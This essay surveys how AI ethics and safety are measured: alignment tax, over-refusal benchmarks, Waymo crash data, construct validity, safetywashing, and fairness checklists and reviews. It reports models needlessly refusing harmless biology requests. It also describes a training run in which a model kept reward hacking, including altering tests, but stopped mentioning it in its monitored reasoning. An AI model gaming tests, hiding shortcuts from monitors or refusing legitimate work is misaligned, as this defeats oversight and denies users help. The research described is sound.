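The usual worry about safety training is that it makes language models less capable, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues, who raised the possibility in 2021 that safety training might weaken a model. By 2025, Huang and colleagues were studying a "safety tax" on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax as the fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If performance stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

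Some models lose a good deal more performance to alignment than others. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports how two small models performed as researchers increased the models' alignment strength from 0 to 2 on an adjustable scale.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, strength 0 | Llama, strength 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, strength 0 | Qwen, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
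| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics, while Llama lost about 2 and gained slightly in general knowledge. Both gave more truthful answers. Whether Qwen got worse overall depends on its use, since it would be a much worse mathematics tutor but might be better at answering questions about medicines.

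*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the alignment tax is larger for smaller models, but these two models are similar in size, so something else must explain the difference. According to the guide, alignment makes a model's knowledge harder to bring out but does not erase it, as forgetting does. If that is right, better training should recover some of the loss. Researchers have tried freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, and using shorter examples of reasoning about safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

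Needless refusals are another part of the tax. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". Researchers measure this with harmless prompts that look harmful, such as the 250 in XSTest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual scoring method, which is to search the responses for refusal words and report the share of prompts that get a real answer.

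Some models refuse far too many harmless requests in sensitive fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts, including 12 benign ones that each model received five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of these 60 trials (91.7%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 25 (41.7%). Both models also refused in all 120 trials with prompts outside the benign category, so all 30 of Opus's additional refusals were of harmless requests.

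However, a model that rarely refuses isn't necessarily better. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 180 trials, so it also answered nearly all the prompts outside the benign category. Twelve benign prompts in one subject are too few to describe a model's general behaviour, and the results also depend on wording. One change in how the researchers framed the prompts raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

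Needless refusals are an ethical problem as well as a commercial one, because a biologist working on a vaccine, for example, may lose useful help. They are false positives, and a developer has to weigh them against the harm a dangerous answer could do.

### When performance is the ethical gain

For a driverless car, avoiding injuries is a large part of performing well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with reported injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to about 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

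Waymo was comparing its own product with human drivers and had many chances to bias the result in its favor, so its method matters. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. It left freeways out of the human figures and adjusted those figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figure, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be smaller but still 74%.

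In an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) removed duplicate and trivial reports from the federal data and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

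The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a careful driver would compare more favourably with Waymo. The results also cannot be extended to other companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

If Waymo's estimate is roughly right, keeping its cars off the road until they were perfect would have led to hundreds of additional injury crashes. The true number may be below 841, since some of the miles, such as those between passengers, did not replace a human-driven trip. But a safety rule that delays a safer product can cause injuries, and a regulator has to count those as well as the crashes the delay prevents.

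## Can ethical considerations be measured like performance?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because people broadly agree on what an injury crash is. Fairness and harmlessness are harder to measure because people disagree about what the words mean. Social scientists have long had this problem with things nobody can observe directly, such as social class or intelligence. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) proposed that AI developers borrow social scientists' methods.

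### From a contested idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels between an idea and a score. The table applies them to the harmlessness of an imaginary chatbot.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | A harmless chatbot doesn't help criminals, insult people, give dangerous medical advice or make users dependent on it |
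| Systematised concept: one explicit definition | It gives no useful help with any crime on a list of 20 |
| Measurement instrument: a way of observing it | 500 requests for such help, and a rule that counts refusals |
| Measurements: the results | It refuses 480 requests, or 96% |

Each step in this measurement omits something. The definition leaves out insults, medical advice and dependence. Refusals are an imperfect sign of even the narrower concept, because a chatbot can decline and then supply the instructions anyway, or agree to help and produce nonsense. If all 500 requests are in English, the test doesn't measure how the chatbot responds in Hindi. A developer who advertises the chatbot as "96% harmless" is using the word in its broad sense after testing only a narrow one. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users might have passed this test easily.

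Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept. The definition is then implicit in the choice of test questions, and only specialists are likely to notice it. If a team writes its definition down first, a nurse or a lawyer who has never built a benchmark can object to it.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks on the result that together assess its construct validity. For the chatbot, a team could check whether the requests cover all 20 crimes (*content validity*) and whether the score agrees with other tests of the same thing (*convergent validity*). The score should be less closely related to tests of different things, such as mathematical skill (*discriminant validity*), and it should help predict what happens with real users (*predictive validity*). The team should also consider how using the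 score will affect the world (*consequential validity*). A test must also be reliable, meaning that running it twice gives similar results, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

Checking a fairness metric cannot establish which definition of fairness to use. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute each calculated their figures correctly but used incompatible measures of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach think that many arguments about fairness metrics are really arguments about what fairness is, which more data won't settle.

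### How well do existing benchmarks measure anything?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

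Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So about six benchmarks in ten had either no definition or one that other experts might reject. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. If those questions come from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

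Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Hutchinson and colleagues had found nearly the same low rate of statistical checks in a sample of 200 papers.

The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are uncertain, and an article with no section on validity may still describe a good test. Even so, the review suggests that performance measures have many of the same faults as ethical ones, which critics of ethical measurement tend to overlook. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, while 18.5% concerned reasoning, another concept that experts define in different ways. Developers use performance measures despite these faults.

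### The case for measuring

The main argument for measuring ethics is that companies will make the decision whether or not anyone measures it. Managers at OpenAI had good figures, including return rates, but their testers were uneasy, and the managers followed the figures. A sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to compare with the return rates.

A number also makes a promise enforceable. A customer can check whether a supplier has kept a promise to refuse no more than 2% of ordinary requests, but not whether it has kept a promise to be "considerate to customers". The engineers who asked what fairness score they had to reach were asking for a standard they could be held to.

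Measurement can also reveal a problem that an earlier measure hid or even encouraged. If developers test only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, they can raise its score, and make it look safer, by making it refuse more of everything. Researchers therefore also test for needless refusals, or *over-refusal*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one score falls perfectly in step as the other rises.)

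Finally, outsiders can read a published test's questions, point out the bad ones and run the test on other models. They would find it much harder to examine a manager's private sense that a product is acceptable.

### Is there a standard to measure against?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that ethics cannot be benchmarked. A benchmark needs questions with correct answers, and they deny that anyone has an answer key for ethics.

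In the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, players see accidents that a driverless car cannot avoid and choose whom it should spare, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. A developer could collect the answers and score a car by how often it agrees with the majority. But the answers only show what the players said they would prefer. If most people would sacrifice an old man to save a young one, it doesn't follow that a car ought to do so.

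Other researchers have proposed testing machines on the moral dilemmas that philosophers use. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would act in both cases because one death is better than five. Followers of Immanuel Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing someone uses them merely as a means. Philosophers designed these cases to bring out such disagreements, so treating one answer as correct defeats their purpose.

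LaCroix and Luccioni then turn to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. *Moral realists* believe that "murder is wrong" states a fact that is true whatever anyone thinks. *Emotivists* believe it expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false, while *error theorists* believe that all such claims are false. Using a benchmark to measure ethics means assuming that the realists are right and that we know the moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni object to researchers taking realism for granted, though they don't try to refute it. They add that even if moral facts exist, no set of test cases could cover the unlimited number of rare situations in the world.

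LaCroix and Luccioni are right that "this model is 83% ethical" makes little sense. However, a test needs only an agreed standard, which doesn't have to be a moral fact. A driving examiner can fail someone for speeding without proving that the speed limit is morally correct, and a hospital can test whether a chatbot follows confidentiality rules. Moral dilemmas are also unusual, since rival moral theories often recommend the same action, as LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge. Rare situations are a problem for performance tests too. No one has tested a pedestrian detector on every possible street, which makes its score incomplete but doesn't make its performance impossible to measure.

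LaCroix and Luccioni allow for limited tests of this kind. They suggest that researchers stop claiming a model is ethical and instead state that it "aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". Researchers would then have to name the values and say whose they are, but choosing those values is still an ethical question.

A related danger is that whoever writes the test settles a contested question for everyone who later uses the score. Suppose Model J scores 90 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness, and Model K scores 70 and 86. With equal weights, J wins 80 to 78. If harmlessness counts for 60% of the total, K wins 79.6 to 78. A buyer who sees only the ranking won't know that it depends on weights someone chose.

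In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Rebecca Johnson criticises a chart in which Anthropic combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single accuracy score. She proposes describing a model's values instead of marking them right or wrong. Her method compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers with the answers people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands'.

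This is more informative than a verdict based on one country's opinions. But a developer still has to decide whether the model should change, and survey results can't settle that, for the same reason that the Moral Machine's can't. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. When Johnson asked an older Google model about the importance of family, it answered differently depending on whether the question used "important" or "unimportant".

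### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Even a developer who has chosen a definition of safety may end up measuring something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety scores mostly reflect *general capability*, the knowledge and reasoning that help a model on many tasks at once. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale.
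2. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. For the 26 chat models, this single combination accounted for about 70% of the variation, and it became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how far the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

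$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in safety. Four of them differ by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120$, or 80%. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. In the table, higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

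| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
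| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Many safety benchmarks track capability, but not all do. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge track it, as other knowledge tests do, but that tests of behaviour do not. A capable model may correctly answer questions about what honesty requires and still flatter the user, and the more capable models did worse on the sycophancy test.

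The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. A *calibrated* model, for example, is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right. A measure that only compares confidence with results had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

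An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off. But the developer can't use the score as evidence of special effort on safety, since a bigger model would probably have scored better anyway. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary progress as safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

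### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. They grouped benchmarks that were meant to measure the same concept. If "bias" is one thing, models that do well on one test of bias should usually do well on the others. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between scores on benchmarks in the same group were often close to zero or negative.

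The researchers also examined BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A sexist model might choose John, but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. This is a serious problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

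The design of a test can affect a model's ranking more than the subject it is meant to measure. Models' rankings for gender bias on one benchmark were closer to their rankings for racial bias on the same benchmark than to their rankings for gender bias on another. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade the answers also gave similar results, whatever they were meant to test.

Two tests of bias can disagree because one is faulty or because each measures a different part of bias, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. In either case, a company can't justify a claim to have measured bias with only one of the scores.

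The same problem affects tests of AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and found three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it came last at recognising safe behaviour in records of other agents' work, labelling only 4% of the safe records as safe. Its AgentHarm result may not reflect caution, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

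Wang and colleagues also found that a program could beat five of 21 models on one benchmark by labelling every record "unsafe". The benchmark uses the F1 score, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. The program catches all of these, which gives it an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

although it cannot tell safe from unsafe at all. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of record would give it 50%, the same as guessing.

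Researchers can misread safety comparisons when they have few models. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety when they compared seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but almost no correlation when they compared 18 (+0.02).

### When a measure becomes a target

Even a good test can become a bad measure once developers use it to choose or train models. This is Goodhart's law, which Ren and colleagues list among the common arguments against giving advanced AI systems ethical goals.

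Part of the effect is statistical and requires no cheating. Suppose a model's score $M$ is its true quality $T$ plus random error, both measured from the average. If the two are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a model with score $M$ is

$$E[T \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, M$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the error. If these are equal, a model that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better. A developer who tries a hundred versions and keeps the highest scorer will select partly for luck.

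Training can do more damage, because it may change the model so that the score no longer reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. One sign is talk of *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. A coding model might, for example, alter the tests its program is supposed to pass. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

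Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, describes how the model's use of shortcuts changed during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

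Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, it would take 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would be four times as common, even though the measure meant to detect them had improved.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, and other models might respond differently. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the original run.

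Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The general lesson is to keep some measures out of training. The drawback is that a developer can't train a model directly to do well on those measures. For a model trained on a sycophancy score, as OpenAI's was, better evidence of sycophancy would come from users' complaints or the judgement of people who read whole conversations.

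### Combining numbers with judgement

No single score can do everything people want from a measure of ethics, but combining several kinds of evidence can offset the weaknesses of each.

Disaggregated evaluation measures results for each group separately, because an average can hide harm to a minority. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the parts of a complex concept separately. Both approaches require enough data for each group or part. If a system makes mistakes about 10% of 2,000 people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. For a group of 100 people with the same error rate, it is about 6 points, so a team could easily miss a real difference or report one that doesn't exist. Developers therefore need larger samples of small groups than their share of users would suggest, or another kind of evidence.

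Expert and user judgement can supply that evidence. A doctor may notice that a chatbot's advice is accurate but would frighten a patient, and a user may notice that it always assumes she is married. A test would miss these problems unless someone had written it to detect them. But experts disagree, users may like being flattered, and a company can choose reviewers who are likely to approve. Judgement works best when reviewers record their concerns before they see the scores, and when someone has to investigate a concern even if the metrics look good. Language models can grade far more answers than people can, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with such graders resemble one another, which is a good reason to check the models' grades against those of people.

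Developers should also state what they did not measure. Bean and colleagues include this in their checklist for new benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues want every safety score to come with an explanation of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. For a city buying a chatbot that advises people on housing benefits, a useful report might state that the chatbot gave correct advice in 94% of 2,000 English cases and 81% of 400 Spanish ones, and that it wrongly refused 3% of ordinary questions. It might add that six housing advisers read 200 conversations and found that the chatbot often discouraged people from appealing, and that the supplier did not test other languages or conversations with people about to lose their homes.

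The city could not use this report to quickly rank the chatbot against its rivals, but it could send urgent cases to a human adviser and ask the supplier to fix the advice on appeals before launch. The city would have had no reason to do either if the supplier had reported only that the chatbot was about 92% accurate.

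## Which methods for bringing ethics into development have been tried, and do they work?

A supplier probably won't notice that its chatbot discourages people from appealing unless someone is required to look for such problems while they can still be fixed. Researchers and companies have designed many methods to make this happen, from a page of questions about a dataset to a panel that can hold back funding. Most trials measure whether developers use a method, or whether they notice more problems when they do. Few check whether the product changed, and none of the trials below counted harms to the people a product affects.

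### Questioning the problem and predicting harms

A bad target is easiest to correct before anyone has trained a model to predict it. If the makers of the hospital tool had asked at the start which sick patients generate little spending, they might have thought of people who struggle to get care. Yet Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that tools for responsible AI mainly cover a model's outputs and offer little for earlier stages. General guides fill some of this gap. Practitioners told Yildirim and colleagues in 2023 that Google's *People + AI Guidebook* had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked.

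Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, built a tool for people who create AI applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model in ordinary words. Many of these people are designers, writers or lawyers with no training in AI. Suppose one of them writes a prompt for an English-to-French translator:

1. A symbol beside the prompt warns of possible risks.
2. Clicking on it opens a sidebar with news articles about similar applications that went wrong, taken from a public database of AI incidents. Below them are possible uses and harms that a language model has suggested.
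3. Another click opens a diagram that links each use to the people it could affect and the harms they could suffer. The user can correct the diagram and add to it. A hospital might use the translator for discharge instructions, for example, and a patient might then take the wrong dose.

The researchers first consulted 10 people at Google who wrote such prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing, but none of the other six did. The researchers then tested the finished tool on 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own. They also said the tool made them think more about users and about harms beyond the immediate ones.

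The improvement in unaided work is encouraging because it suggests that people learned something and didn't just copy the software's list. But Farsight doesn't help anyone reduce the harms it predicts, so we can't know from the trial whether the participants would build safer applications. Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. The researchers cite this as a known problem in computer security, where people learn to ignore alerts.

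### Describing the data

Developers often train models on data that somebody else collected for another purpose. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with written answers to standard questions about why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it should not be used for.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers recognize ethical problems. She gave 23 machine learning engineers an ethically troublesome task involving a facial recognition dataset, and gave some of them a datasheet as well. The engineers worked on their own computers and thought aloud. Those with a datasheet opened it, mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without, and relied on it heavily to work out exactly what was wrong.

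A datasheet could reveal that a collection of faces includes few dark-skinned women. Boyd cites an earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, which found facial analysis error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. An engineer who knows what a dataset contains can look for such gaps in the data before training. But Boyd's trial was small and used an invented task. Eight of the participants were students, and none had to deliver the model to a manager.

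Boyd's engineers also had a complete datasheet to read, but someone has to write one. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions about their data. The participants often had trouble putting readers' needs first and supplying what someone new to the data would need to know. Someone who has used a table for two years may no longer notice that a column called "status" needs explaining. Datasheets therefore seem to work when they are good, but the people best placed to write them may need help, and they gain little from doing so.

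### Checklists and toolkits

A fairness checklist lists things to do or discuss at each stage of a project. Madaio, Wortman Vaughan, Stark and Wallach published a well-known one in 2020. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they designed it with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, asking them what they already did about fairness, what they wanted from a checklist and how it could fit into their organisations. The practitioners' involvement is a reason to expect the checklist to be practical, but it doesn't show that products became fairer.

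Developers now seem to use fairness checklists more. Deng and colleagues report that these checklists were rarely part of daily work at the time of the 2020 study. In a 2024 study, Madaio and others observed data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to suit their projects and adding them to tools they already used.

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates fairness metrics for a model and may also adjust the model to improve them. Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool are free examples. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners hardly knew these toolkits. Since 2023, researchers have found many teams using and adapting them, and practitioners praise the toolkits for saving them from writing everything from scratch.

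However, people often use the tools wrongly. Deng and colleagues describe several cases:

- Data scientists whom Kaur and others studied in 2020 trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model.
- In a 2022 study that Deng led, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex.
- Many practitioners in a 2023 study by Balayn and others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked.

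Deleting the column for a trait like sex seldom removes bias because other information, such as job history, can reveal the trait. It also makes the bias harder to measure. The hospital tool's makers left out race, but the tool still underestimated Black patients' needs.

Running every metric is risky for a statistical reason. Suppose a model is unfair, and each of 10 metrics has a 20% chance of making it look fair. If the metrics were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

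$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its system look fair. A toolkit makes this easier by putting all the metrics in one place. Teams can avoid the problem by choosing the metric beforehand and writing down why.

Poor training explains much of the misuse. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the necessary expertise. Another cause is that the methods are too general, according to more than 100 of the papers. Bughin's 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply big technology firms' guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

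The methods also fit some products badly. Most fairness toolkits are designed for models that sort people into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". They offer almost nothing to a team that needs to know whether its chatbot manipulates lonely users over a long conversation. A recommender system changes what people see and therefore what they click on, and those clicks then change the system, so a single test on stored data can miss the harm. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a method for a particular application, field or stage of development.

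### Impact assessments and records of test results

An impact assessment is a document in which a team sets out what a system is for, whom it could affect, what might go wrong and what the team will do about it. One of the 19 tailored methods is a template for such assessments, which Bogucka and others designed in 2024 with AI developers and compliance specialists. Deng and colleagues report that participants praised it for matching the requirements of the European Union's AI Act while remaining usable in ordinary development work. A form that suits both lawyers and engineers avoids duplicated work, and people are more likely to complete it. But the participants' approval does not show that the template made their systems safer.

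Practitioners fear that responsible AI is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. For example, if a template has a field for "measures to reduce bias", a team can write "we balanced the training data" without checking whether that reduced any group's error rate. A better field would require each group's error rate before and after the change, because the team would have to measure the effect to fill it in.

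Model cards are meant to pass such results on to whoever uses the model. Deng and colleagues found that more companies now produce them, but readers still have trouble comparing them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Evaluation Cards* without giving developers another form to fill in. Their software gathers published results from developers and others and puts them into one format. It replaces a bare claim such as "0.994 on MATH" with a full path that names the family of benchmarks, the collection, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. It also shows who ran the test and warns readers about missing settings, incomplete documentation and disagreements between sources.

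The researchers applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation present for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Comparable results from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 51.9% |

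When a developer and an outsider had tested the same thing, the outsider supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developer supplied none. The documentation figure depends on the researchers' own demanding list of what to include, and developers may keep some settings where the software cannot read them. Even so, it is alarming that different organisations' results diverge in about half the cases that can be checked, because 98.2% of pairs have only one source and so cannot be compared.

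Evaluation Cards are therefore already useful for showing buyers what they don't know, but the cards cannot supply a fairness result that nobody has published. The researchers have not yet shown that a hospital or a city would choose a better model with the cards than without them.

### Making money or publication depend on it

The methods described so far are all easy to skip. Stanford University tried tying an ethics review to grant funding, which researchers badly want. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes this Ethics and Society Review, which applies to grants from a large AI institute at the university. Ordinary research ethics committees protect the people who take part in a study, and under American rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. The Ethics and Society Review was designed to cover those effects.

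Applicants add a short statement to their proposal describing the main risks to society, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how the research design reflects those principles. The institute first selects on merit the proposals it wants to fund. A panel of academics from fields such as anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science then reads the statements and talks to the applicants about any problems. The institute releases the money only after this review. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

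In one example, researchers want to build an AI system that helps students stay in education. The system might learn to focus on students who are easy to keep, since that would raise its success rate fastest. The researchers could respond by recruiting an expert on marginalised students and testing whether the system works equally well for different groups. Both changes are much easier to make at the proposal stage than after the system is built.

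The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the applicants at least once for all the large grants and 29% of the small ones. The most common topics were harm to minorities, whom to involve in the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

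This is some of the best evidence for any of these methods, because it concerns real projects and changes to their design. But it relies on researchers' own reports, and there was no comparison group of projects without a review. Participants hoping for another grant also have a reason to speak favorably of the review, though Bernstein and colleagues had outside researchers conduct the interviews.

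Other funders have asked about social impact for years but have usually been less successful at getting applicants to discuss risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that many funders' application criteria refer to public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm.

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference tried a similar requirement at the other end of a project, telling authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a random sample of 300 statements from the 1,899 accepted papers. The table gives the share of these statements that discussed some common subjects, whether as a benefit or a harm.

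| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30.0% |
| Bias and fairness | 24.0% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Generalisability | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Environment | 10.0% |
| Labour | 6.3% |

The requirement got researchers to write about subjects they had usually ignored. Birhane and colleagues had found no mention of potential harm in 98% of the most cited papers from earlier years. But many authors answered a question about society by praising the same technical qualities that papers already praised, most often efficiency. Some listed only benefits. One paper on reinforcement learning described the advantages of its method and then added that, like any such method, it might have military uses.

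Most statements were also short, at about 100 words. In a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. The conference had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and authors wrote the statements after they had chosen their data and finished their experiments.

NeurIPS now uses a checklist of 16 questions, one of which concerns broader impacts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to reason, answers that question "N/A" because it "mainly focuses on the technical contributions" and, it states, has no direct effect on society. The checklist's instructions allow this answer. They state that many papers are foundational research, and that a paper on a general training method need not mention that the method could speed up the making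 of deepfakes.

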